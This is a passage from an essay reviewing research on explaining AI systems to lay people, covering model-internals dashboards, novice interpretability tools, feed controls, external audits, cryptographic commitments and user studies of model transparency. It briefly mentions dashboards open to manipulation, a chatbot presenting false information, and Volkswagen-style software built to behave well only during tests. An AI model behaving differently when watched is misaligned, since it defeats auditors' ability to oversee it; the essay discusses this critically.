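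The evidence that the chart increased trust is weak. Of ten comparisons between the groups, only the difference in trust reached statistical significance, and it barely did. Trust also grew by similar amounts in both groups over the session, so part of the difference may have existed before anyone saw a chart. People predicted the traits only once, before the chart appeared, so the study can't show whether seeing it would have made their predictions more accurate. A better test would include a third group that saw a chart with random scores. If that group trusted its chatbots as much as the group that saw real scores, the real scores would not have caused the extra trust.

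A good reading can help users anticipate a chatbot's behaviour. One participant who had asked for truth and honesty described seeing on the chart that the chatbot did not prioritise either, then watching it present false information.

### Tools for novices

Displays built from a model's internals can also be too complicated for lay people. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) try to solve this with a web application that analyses how a language model completes a prompt such as "The capital of France is". ELIA draws a heatmap of which input words mattered, a map of which kind of task the prompt resembles, and a graph of the features active in each layer. A second AI model takes each picture as input and explains it in plain language.

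Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA and answered three multiple-choice questions about each of its three pages. Those who were new to language models got 95% right, and those with the most experience got 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the written accounts helped novices to catch up. The accounts may have helped, but no group used ELIA without them, and questions that nearly everyone answers correctly can't reveal much of a gap. Computer science students are also not typical lay people, and the main graph often overwhelmed even them.

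ELIA checks its own text, which few such tools do. It splits each explanation into separate claims and compares them with the data behind the picture. Between 86.8% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of analysis. A program checks the numbers by simple comparison. The model that wrote the explanation judges the vaguer claims, although strict rules limit what it can accept. In one example, it approved a statement about the early layers partly because it is "a well-established general principle" that early layers handle grammar. That principle makes the claim plausible, but it isn't evidence of what the model being explained did with this prompt.

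Passing the check also shows only that the words match the graph. To test whether the graph matches the model, Eidt and Feldhus switched off the features marked as important in the graph. This changed the probability of the model's output much more than switching off random features did.

Novices may be too easily satisfied to notice an inadequate display. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) added three explanation methods, including a form of SHAP, to DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. They tested it on ten novices and ten experts. At least 80% of participants completed each task. The novices tended to rate the explanations more highly and trust the system more readily, while the experts complained more about missing detail. Showing the three explanations one after another, instead of together, made no clear difference to satisfaction,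 though with ten people in each group only a large effect would have been detectable.

PatchLens is a browser tool that lets novices test an interpretation of a language model's activity for themselves. It translates the activity at each layer into the closest words (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). For example, the model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". In a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the activity at the word "Tower" in layer 20 is closest to "France", with "Paris" in third place. If the user drags the cell showing this activity onto the Colosseum prompt, it replaces the original activity there and the model answers "Paris".

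The drag shows that the cell held information that could change the answer, which reading the cell could not show. This conclusion covers only one cell and one pair of prompts, and Lincroft and colleagues point out that researchers would repeat the swap across many cells and prompts before generalizing.

A study of 61 non-experts compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a language model is built. PatchLens users wrote many more experiments of their own, and 21 of the 32 made up at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. They also found the work slightly less demanding. But they answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions about language models correctly, compared with 8.66 for the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result rules out any sizeable advantage for PatchLens on this test. PatchLens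 users rated their own understanding, if anything, a little higher. The questions covered general facts, so they may have missed what people learn by experimenting. Nobody has yet shown that PatchLens helps a lay person catch a chatbot's mistakes.

### Editing what a feed has recorded

The most widely available displays of this kind are on social media. In December 2025, Instagram announced a control called Your Algorithm in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*. It first covered Reels, the app's short videos, and Instagram later extended it to the Explore page. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Enables More User Control Over Reels Feed*, the control shows people the topics the system has inferred they like, with sample videos, and lets them add or remove topics and choose some they never want to see. Search Engine Land notes that TikTok's earlier Manage Topics tool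 is less personal, because users choose from general categories such as travel or current affairs.

This design is close to TalkTuner's. A list of inferred interests is easy to read, and people can judge most of it immediately because they know what they like. But the name "Your Algorithm" overstates what the list shows. People can't tell from it how much the topics count in the ranking, or whether the ranking system uses them at all, since a separate program might just be summarising their viewing afterwards.

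The company also decides which controls exist. Instagram brought the feature to its main feed in June 2026, but Bell (2026) reported in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people could not use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. That is probably one of the first things many users would ask for. *User Control*, the list of controls from Instagram's owner, Meta, does include other options, such as a Facebook tab for updates from friends and custom feeds on the Threads app.

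People other than a platform's owner can build feed controls. *PILOT* (2025) describes one that researchers built for the social network Bluesky. Users could react to posts as they browsed, write explicit rules, or say what they wanted in ordinary language, and they switched between these methods depending on what they were doing. More powerful controls did not always take more effort to use. Users cared about whether they could understand what the system had recorded about them and verify that a change had worked.

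### Who checks the gauge?

Users' opinions of an interface are poor evidence that its controls work or that what it displays is correct. Springer and Whittaker cite an experiment in which people felt happier with their news feed when they had controls that did nothing. They cite another in which people rated a system's output as moderately accurate when it was completely random.

Users can do some checking themselves. Someone with TalkTuner can pin an attribute, ask the same question again and compare the answers. This is harder with a trait like sycophancy, because a person who is enjoying a chatbot's agreement may not notice a problem. Separating a real effect from chance also takes many comparisons, which few people will make.

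Outside experts could make those comparisons, but checking a display of a model's internals requires access to the weights, as the neuron studies did. If a company put a dashboard like TalkTuner's on a private chatbot, outsiders could see the readings but not what they were connected to inside the model. The company might also prefer a dashboard that looks reassuring, and the dashboard might be open to manipulation like that demonstrated by Heo and colleagues.

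Controls are easier to test than readings, because outsiders can use them and see what happens. Computer scientists at Northwestern University did this with TikTok after users complained that the app kept showing them videos they had rejected. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* reports that pressing "not interested" changed what TikTok recommended, but only for a while. The unwanted videos gradually came back unless the user kept rejecting them. A user who pressed the button once and saw the feed improve would have had good reason to think it worked.

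## The case for testing what systems do instead of explaining how

Some scholars think that society should check most learned systems from the outside, as the Northwestern researchers did with TikTok's button. They go further than Burrell, who listed audits among her partial remedies. They doubt that a lay person gains much from an explanation of how a system works, and would rather have someone competent test whether its outputs are accurate and fair.

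### Seeing inside without gaining control

Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing*, dispute the assumption that people who can see inside a system will know how it works and be able to govern it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people "gorillas", engineers with full access to the system could not say exactly where the fault lay. Seeing how a system works may change nothing if nobody can act on it, and the data-broker industry has so far withstood calls for openness. An organisation can also make an incriminating page hard to find by answering a request for records with a printout of everything it has, which may run to hundreds of reams of paper.

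Ananny and Crawford propose looking "across" a system instead of inside it, by studying the company, the users and the people affected along with the code. They offer questions to ask, such as who has the power to change the system, but no test that an inspector could run.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, an article on European data protection law, Edwards and Veale warn of a "transparency fallacy". They compare explanations to online consent, where people tick a box under a privacy policy they have not read and cannot negotiate. A right to an explanation could become a similar formality, because each person would have to request the explanation, understand it and act on it, and most lack the time, money or expertise. Discrimination also tends to affect groups, and one person's explanation will not reveal it. Tom could get an accurate account of why the bank refused him and still not know whether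 it approves similar people from other neighbourhoods.

Edwards and Veale also worry that simplified explanations may fail the people who most want them. These explanations fit typical cases best, but people with unusual circumstances may be the most likely to ask for one. Edwards and Veale knew of no research on whether this happens. They would give regulators and campaign groups the power to review the accuracy and bias of whole systems. But they see some use for explanations, especially ones that let people change their own data and see what the system does.

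### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't certain why it works. People who would accept a well-tested black box in medicine argue that evidence of benefit justifies these prescriptions, and that it would also justify using a diagnostic model.

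They add that plausible explanations have misled doctors badly. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because these people had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

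On this argument, a hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate black box will misdiagnose patients it could have helped. Some critics have called that choice a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends readable systems against this charge. The charge depends on a real difference in accuracy, which is often small for tabular data like patient records.

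Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give the philosophical version of the argument. They write about computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to check. They borrow the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that mostly produces true ones. Goldman's example is an espresso machine, whose owner doesn't need to know how it works. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow likely if the machine is reliable, but is just luck if it isn't.

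The owner does need some reason to think it reliable. For simulations, Durán and Formanek list four such reasons: tests of the program against its mathematics and against measurements, agreement between differently built models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own. They also want reasons to trust the tests themselves, and admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

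They think the argument extends to other uses of computers where suitable checks exist, but some of these checks work poorly for learned models. A flu simulation starts from a mathematical model of how infection spreads, and programmers can compare the program with it. A loan model has no such theory to be compared with. Agreement between several loan models is weak evidence if they all learned from the same records, because they may share the records' faults. The case for trusting a learned model therefore depends mostly on how well it has done in tests and in use.

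### Loan officers are opaque too

Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant over a scruffy one largely on first impression, then cite income or employment as the reason and sincerely believe it. People are often wrong about their own motives, yet nobody expects loan officers to show how their brains reached a decision.

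This is an argument against explaining a model's inner workings, but Zerilli and colleagues still support some kind of right to an explanation. They want these explanations to resemble the reasons people give each other, which are usually one or two decisive considerations stated in a few sentences.

Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that some situations justify a higher standard for algorithms. One difference is scale. An officer who dislikes Tom's neighbourhood affects the applicants at one branch, but a model with the same bias affects everyone who applies to the bank. Scale also makes the model easier to test, because an auditor can give it the same application a thousand times with small changes, which a human officer would soon notice.

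### Counting a model's mistakes

Audits of this kind are older than machine learning. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which people all used the same strategy to negotiate for new cars. Women and members of minorities got worse prices than white men, and the researchers could show this without knowing what the sellers were thinking.

An audit of a lending model's errors also requires records of who repaid. A bank normally has these only for people it lent to, so suppose an auditor uses 2,000 loans that Tom's bank made before it had the model. In this invented example, half the loans went to group A and half to group B, and in each group 800 people repaid and 200 did not. The auditor runs the model on the applications for these loans and compares its decisions with whether each borrower repaid.

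| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, but the model would refuse | 80 of 800 (10%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Did not repay, but the model would approve | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All mistakes | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The model is right 80% of the time in both groups, so a report that gave only its accuracy would hide that it is twice as likely to refuse a reliable borrower from group B as one from group A. Chance would almost never produce such a gap with 800 reliable borrowers in each group, but it easily could with 40 in each, where the difference would be 4 refusals against 8.

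The bank might answer that its refusals are equally sound in both groups. It would refuse 160 people from group A, of whom 80 repaid, and 320 from group B, of whom 160 repaid, so half of the refusals in each group are mistakes. Both descriptions are correct. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more, because the audit can't be used to determine that.

If Tom is in group B, he learns that about half of the refusals in his group are mistakes, but not whether his own is one of them, what counted against him, or whether paying off his debt would help. The averages can also hide mistakes that affect a smaller group. Suppose 20 of the reliable borrowers in group A had credit histories from abroad and the model refused every one. Those refusals would be among the 80 mistakes already in the table, and the auditor would notice the pattern only if they thought to count those borrowers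 separately.

In a summary of their work, *Accountable algorithms* (2016), Kroll and colleagues agreed that testing a black box on a broad range of inputs can reveal some kinds of discrimination. But in their later article they ranked such testing as the least powerful way to examine software, because it often can't show what caused a result. They mention a study of online advertising in which changing a user's stated gender changed the job adverts shown, but the researchers could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the result would hold beyond their data.

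### Proving that the bank followed its own rule

Kroll and colleagues propose instead that designers build systems whose operators can prove certain facts about them while keeping the code secret. In Tom's case, the bank would publish a cryptographic commitment to its model before taking any applications. A commitment is a short piece of data. Nobody can work out the model from it, and the bank can't later substitute a different model without being caught.

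When Tom applies, the bank makes two more commitments, one to his data and one to its decision. It then issues a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone with the right software confirm that the sealed model produces the sealed decision from the sealed data. The proof reveals nothing else about them. If Tom goes to court, a judge can order the bank to open the commitments.

Tom can then be sure that the bank used the model it had committed to and didn't change it after seeing his application. Publishing the code would not prove this. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a lottery whose code is completely public, but whose operator could still rerun the draw until a favoured ticket won. A zero-knowledge proof can also establish some facts about the model itself, for instance that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed.

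However, a bank can follow a bad rule consistently. Kroll and colleagues say their method guarantees only "procedural regularity", meaning that the same announced rule was applied to everyone. They also say the method can be inefficient for some applications. Tom would also have to trust whoever wrote the software that checks the proof, though he could use software from someone other than the bank.

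### Reasons to plan and to object

Tom cannot learn what to do next from either the audit or the proof. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues that people are owed more because they have an important interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. Vredenburgh is concerned with hierarchical institutions that people have not freely chosen to deal with. In an interview with Stanford University, Vredenburgh argued that individuals are owed explanations when AI makes decisions that affect their lives, because without reasons they have no basis to object.

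April, the rejected job applicant, illustrates both halves of this interest. She can't plan her next application around an error rate, and she can't tell the employer that it misread her employment history if she doesn't know that her history counted against her. Vredenburgh thinks she is owed an explanation of the rules behind the decision and of what justifies them, which doesn't require describing the model's weights. On this point Vredenburgh is closer to Zerilli and colleagues than the dispute over transparency might suggest.

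Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that there is such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Vredenburgh's argument for the right requires that nothing else could protect the same interest, but a new review by a human might correct an unfair decision without explaining it. It is harder to see what could replace an explanation for someone who wants to do better next time.

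### When a good record stops being a guide

Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. Asthma patients in the hospital records did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have put asthma patients in danger.

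Defenders of testing reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under the usual care, and that hospitals should use a model only for decisions it has been tested on. This is sound advice, but testing the model's accuracy on the old records would not have revealed the problem. A tester could have found it without looking inside the model, by adding asthma to a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall, but only if they had thought to try asthma. Someone who could read the model would have had a better chance of noticing. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

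Auditors also learn little from a record if the system has changed since the test. Kroll and colleagues report that American voting software often has to pass certification, but that officials then used updated versions that had not passed in many cases. A commitment would help, since it can show that the version in use is the one the auditors examined. It would not help against a system built to behave well during tests, as Volkswagen's engine software was. Auditors can guard against that by checking real decisions that the company didn't know they would examine.

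### Who reads the audit?

Legislators have started to require checks that don't depend on each person asking for an explanation. Edwards and Veale point to the impact assessments and voluntary certification schemes in the EU's data protection law. In July 2026 Illinois passed an act that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits cover AI developers rather than banks' lending, so they are unlikely to give Tom error rates for loan applicants.

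Publishing an audit doesn't ensure that anyone can use it. *Transparent to whom* (2018) argues that holding algorithms accountable requires a critical audience. In the invented audit above, the bank could truthfully announce that its model was 80% accurate in both groups, and a reader would need some training to ask about the reliable borrowers it refused. The trained journalists Burrell hoped for could ask, and so could a campaign group.

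Most people who take aspirin have never read a clinical trial and rely on others to have checked the drug. Lay people could rely on auditors of AI systems in the same way, but they would need reasons to trust the auditor. Without any knowledge of machine learning, they could ask who paid for the audit, whether the company chose the test cases, and whether it could stop the auditor from publishing a bad result.

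## Does showing more of the model help people predict it and catch its mistakes?

People who rely on an auditor don't need to see the model, but Rudin argues for readable models on the assumption that people who can see one will notice what it leaves out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a similar assumption in four experiments, in which 3,800 lay people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model ignored something fairly obvious, and people who could read its formula corrected for this less than people who couldn't.

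### Pricing apartments with a model

The apartments came from sales on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each one, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. Everyone who had a model also saw the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two of the eight features or all of them, and the researchers either displayed the weights (an open model) or hid them (a closed one). The open two-feature model was nearly as simple as the mileage formula:

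predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first study, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each. Four groups then looked at twelve more with a model. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group worked without a model.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers invented the final one, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000, or $1,516,000. Few buyers would pay an extra $700,000 for a second and third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment, so a sensible user should estimate a price well below the model's.

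People with the open two-feature model were much better than the other groups at guessing their model's predictions. The paper's test statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average). But people who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On the ten ordinary apartments, the model's prices were more accurate than people's own estimates, so they would have done better to copy the model. The estimates of people with the open two-feature model differed from its prices about as much as those of people with the closed eight-feature model. The gap between the two groups, about 0.06 standard deviations, could easily be chance. The study had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of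 $50,000.

For the apartment with three bathrooms, people with any model gave higher prices than people without one, and those who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated figure than those who couldn't. Based on the variances in the paper, the gap between those who could see the weights and those who couldn't was about $37,000. That is small for an apartment priced at $1.5 million, but supporters of openness would expect the opposite effect.

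The evidence is less clear for the other odd apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights did not stay significantly closer to the model's price, although a later analysis found that their estimates were further from the actual price. A second study, with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave much the same results.

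### Why people missed the extra bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload from a screen full of weights might have kept people from noticing an odd apartment. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People had first guessed the model's output, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own price. Those who knew the formula guessed high, while those who didn't apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout and guessed lower.

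In the third study, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their prices. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees the model's $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 scores 0.5. Scores for the open two-feature model and the closed eight-feature model did not differ significantly. Calling the closed model a "human expert" made no significant difference either. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's estimates for the odd apartments about as well as everyone else, perhaps because they had already noticed the bathrooms when they made their first estimate.

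The fourth study tested the overload explanation on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. The researchers removed the step of guessing the model's output so that nobody could anchor on that guess. They also showed half of the participants a red message beside the odd apartments, pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account.

The figures below, calculated from the paper's test statistics, show how much closer people stayed to the inflated price when they could see the weights.

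| Study | Apartment with three bathrooms | Effect of seeing the weights (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 726 sq ft | 0.19 |
| 2: prices cut to a tenth | 726 sq ft | 0.34 |
| 3: own estimate first | 726 sq ft | 0.01 |
| 4: no message | 726 sq ft | 0.37 |
| 4: message | 726 sq ft | 0.00 |
| 4: no message | 350 sq ft | 0.35 |
| 4: message | 350 sq ft | 0.16 |

The harm returned in the fourth study, so anchoring on a guess about the model can't fully explain it. The message removed the harm for the larger apartment and roughly halved it for the smaller one, though the second reduction could be due to chance. The message also helped people with the closed model, so it is useful whether or not a system shows its weights.

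The researchers suggest that software could warn users about unusual cases, ask them for their own estimate first, or hide the weights until they ask to see them. To give warnings, the software must be able to recognise an unusual case, which was easy in this study because the researchers had chosen the apartments themselves.

### When the fullest explanation worked best

In an earlier study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues expected overload but didn't find it. They gave 17 people with no background in computer science up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. For each person, the recommender found 15 listeners with similar tastes, picked artists those listeners played, and used 100 decision trees to predict which songs the person would like.

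The researchers varied the soundness and completeness of the explanations. Soundness, which is close to faithfulness, is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system. For example, replacing the 100 trees with a rule about one feature, such as loudness, makes an explanation less sound. Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers, so showing only five of the 15 similar listeners makes it less complete.

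The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct and incorrect statements about the recommender. Three of the four highest scores came from the group whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete, and the best was 8.4. People whose explanations were sound but incomplete had some of the lowest scores. They saw detailed pictures of the decision trees but no chart of the whole process. People with highly sound explanations expressed an average of 7.0 doubts and questions each, compared with 3.3 for the others.

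Even complete information did not always prevent misunderstandings. One sheet listed every feature the recommender used, yet all 17 people at some point assumed it had other information, such as the tone of the singer's voice.

Each group had four or five people, so these comparisons are only suggestive. The sessions also lasted up to two hours, and a researcher asked after every song why the system had chosen it, which is more like a lesson than the way most people use a recommender. Participants in the apartment studies had less time and had to estimate a price. A full explanation may well help someone studying a system but distract someone trying to get a job done. Kulesza and colleagues tested only the first kind of use, and they did not ask participants to spot bad recommendations.

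### Longer rules and new words

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured separately how much difficulty each kind of detail added. Participants used written rules to choose meals or medicines for aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. Under one rule, an alien who was calm, or who was grumpy on a rainy day, should get dairy or vegetables. People had to pick something that fitted the rules, check a suggestion against them, or say whether a change in the circumstances would affect whether the suggestion was right.

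Each extra line added about a second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each new concept added about six seconds, so going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds. Repeating the same conditions in several rules made no reliable difference.

People took between 8 and 13 seconds longer when the rules used named concepts than when the same conditions were written out each time. A named concept is a word that the designer defines once, for a combination such as "rainy and grumpy", and then uses in the rules. Lage and colleagues had expected the names to save time, and they suggest that the names may have made the rules harder to scan. An abstraction layer could have the same problem, because a new label shortens the display but gives the reader something else to look up. People who use a system every day might learn the labels and stop being slowed down by them, but the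 experiments were too short to show this.

None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. Someone reading an explanation on a phone may not take that extra time.

The results also come only from people who had already shown that they could use the rules. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Some of those excluded were probably rushing to get paid, but others, whom designers most need to know about, may have found the rules too difficult.

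### Letting people change the inputs

Another way to show more of a model is to let people try it out. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues asked 199 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about algorithms, to work out how a program judged applicants to a graduate school. The program was a linear model that used 15 facts about each applicant to give one of four answers, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

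The researchers compared four displays. Two showed a bar chart of how the weighted facts added up to the decision, and two hid the calculation. In each pair, one display let people change an applicant's details and see the resulting decision, while the other only let them browse fixed examples. A control group saw a plain list of the facts the program considered. Everyone then took a 12-question quiz. Some questions left a fact unnamed, so that people couldn't answer by assuming that good grades help.

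| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Fixed examples, calculation hidden | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed examples, calculation shown | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Adjustable inputs, calculation hidden | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Adjustable inputs, calculation shown | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Three of the four displays were reliably better than the list. The exception was fixed examples with no calculation. Changing the inputs helped more than seeing the calculation did. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to run the model to find out how it behaves. Changing the inputs also works for systems whose owners won't reveal the weights.

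People took at least twice as long with the adjustable displays as with the list, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. A fairer comparison would give every group the same amount of time. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong, on a model far simpler than most models in use. Cheng and colleagues found no sign that the displays worked better for people with more education or technical experience, and they found no change in trust.

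### Rules or weights

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether people find lists of rules or sums of weighted features easier to use. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested both formats on 340 people, using one neural network that predicted wine quality from chemistry and another that predicted whether mushrooms were edible. Participants saw a small decision tree, a set of weights, or a mixture of the two. These post-hoc explanations matched the network's answer in 90% of the cases shown.

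Each person predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes from memory. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. People who had the tree in view were right 74.8% of the time for wine and 78.7% for mushrooms, but from memory they were right 63.9% of the time for each. For people who had weights, having the explanation in view made no significant difference.

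Neither weights nor rules were better overall. When people had to remember the explanation, they predicted the wine network better with weights (72.3%) than with rules (63.9%). When they could see the explanation, they predicted the mushroom network better with rules (78.7%) than with weights (65.6%). The researchers think the mushroom data suited a tree because the features had less straightforward effects, and the mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. A designer therefore can't choose the right form just by knowing who the users are.

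In another 40 cases, people had to change one feature so that the network would give the other answer, and they did worse. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. The difference was not significant for mushrooms.

The explanations may have caused some of these failures. A tree gives an exact threshold, such as an alcohol level, and people shown rules tended to make cautious changes. But the tree only approximates the network, so even someone who understands the rule perfectly may fail to alter the network's answer with a change that just crosses the threshold. When Rawshan and colleagues simulated the participants' reasoning on a computer, larger changes succeeded more often.

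The researchers also compared three weights with six, and trees two levels deep with trees three levels deep, and found no significant effect. The range was narrower than in the apartment studies, where people had trouble with eight weights, so the results don't conflict. Another 300 people failed the comprehension questions and did not take part, so the sample again left out many of those who struggle most. Because everyone saw some kind of explanation, the experiment can't show how much better people did than they would have without one.

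### How much people want to be told

The amount of detail people want may differ from the amount that helps them. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports a field experiment with 103 students in an online course who graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient or careless graders. One group saw only their final grade, a second also read how the adjustment worked, and a third saw all of this plus the individual grades their peers had given.

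The amount of information affected trust only among students whose grade was clearly lower than the one they had given themselves. Their average trust, on a scale from 0 to 6, was 3.02 with the grade alone, 3.72 with the explanation, and 2.77 with the individual grades added. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for a medium amount of information. However, the individual grades may have given students a good reason to doubt the result, for instance if their classmates had disagreed widely. In that case, the lower trust would not be a sign of overload. The study didn't test whether anyone could predict a grade or find a mistake in one.

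Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, found that people preferred detailed explanations of the data a system had learned from to summaries, even though the detailed ones took more mental effort. According to the project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), the study put 32 people in four groups and used a real-estate recommendation tool. People also rated the system as fairer and easier to understand when the explanations were detailed.

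Revealing the detail in steps, as Springer and Whittaker recommend, did not effectively reduce the effort, though people felt they learned more that way. The project page describes this result more favourably than the published abstract does. Each group had about eight people, so neither account is strong evidence.

### Overload or misplaced trust?

People predict a model's output better when they can do its whole calculation in their heads, follow a rule on the screen, or try out different inputs. Seeing a model's formula doesn't necessarily help them catch its mistakes, because the formula shows only what the model takes into account. To notice that the model leaves something out, a person has to look at the case and know what is normal.

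Seeing the model's weights helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find its mistakes. They designed their odd apartments after noticing how much the model added to the price for an extra bathroom. They were looking for faults and did not have to estimate prices. This supports publishing a model for experts to inspect, even if the people who use it every day are better off with a simpler screen.

The evidence that showing people more of a model makes its mistakes harder to catch comes from one kind of model and a few unusual apartments. In the other experiments, people predicted what a system would do, described it or rated it. Even in the alien studies' checking task, people judged whether a suggestion followed the rules, not whether the rules were good.

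The cause of the harm is uncertain too. The red message's effect is consistent with overload, since the message pointed out what people might have missed. But it also included a request to take the odd layout into account, so it could have changed the minds of people who had noticed the bathrooms and trusted the model anyway.

A third possibility is that people had adopted the formula as their own idea of what apartments cost. In a pilot for the third study, people with the open two-feature model gave first estimates that were closer to the model's price, even before seeing that price. They may have come to believe from earlier apartments that a bathroom is worth $350,000.

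A new experiment could separate these explanations by adding two groups to the usual open and closed ones. The first would use a closed model on a screen crowded with unrelated numbers, such as a property-tax calculation. The second would learn the model's formula beforehand but not see it on the screen. After pricing an unusual apartment, everyone would say from memory how many bathrooms it had.

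| Measure | If overload is the cause | If misplaced trust is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with unrelated numbers on screen | Worse than with the closed model | Same as with the closed model |
| Correction with the formula learned, then hidden | Same as with the closed model | Worse than with the closed model |
| Memory of the bathrooms with the open model | Worse than with the closed model | Same as with the closed model |

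People who had adopted the formula would give the same results as people who trusted the model too much. To tell them apart, the researchers could ask participants to price the apartment before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had adopted the formula would already price it too high, while the others would have no prediction to copy yet. Detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, about the size found in the fourth study, would take roughly 130 people in each group, fewer than that study used.

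## Do people who feel they understand an AI system rely on it more wisely?

People who read an explanation usually have a sense of how well they understood it, and that sense affects whether they check the system's advice. If it is accurate, designers can find out whether an explanation works by asking users. Psychologists had reason to doubt its accuracy before explainable AI became a field.

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that laypeople overestimate how well they understand how things work, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated their understanding of everyday devices and natural phenomena, then lowered their ratings after having to explain them or apply what they knew. The illusion appears with bicycles, crossbows, tides and rainbows, and later researchers found it for voting and mental disorders. It is weaker for facts, such as the names of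 capitals, and for the plots of films.

One suggested cause is that people who can name the parts of a device assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that a complex explanation has no obvious end, so people who can explain only half of how a bicycle's gears work may not notice the gap. They would notice at once if they couldn't name a country's capital.

### Sixteen loans and a test

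Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people reading AI explanations. Their participants played private lenders on an invented lending website. A table showed 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted by a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each fact about the borrower was shaded according to its Shapley share. The researchers watched 40 people use the table, then ran the study online with 107 more. Both times, participants rated how well they understood the system, took a test, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings were lower after the test.

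Shapley shares seem likely to produce this illusion. They show every fact the model uses and how much each one counted for a given borrower. But they hide how the facts interact, as they did for Nina and Tom, so a rule that someone picks up from a few loans may fail on the next.

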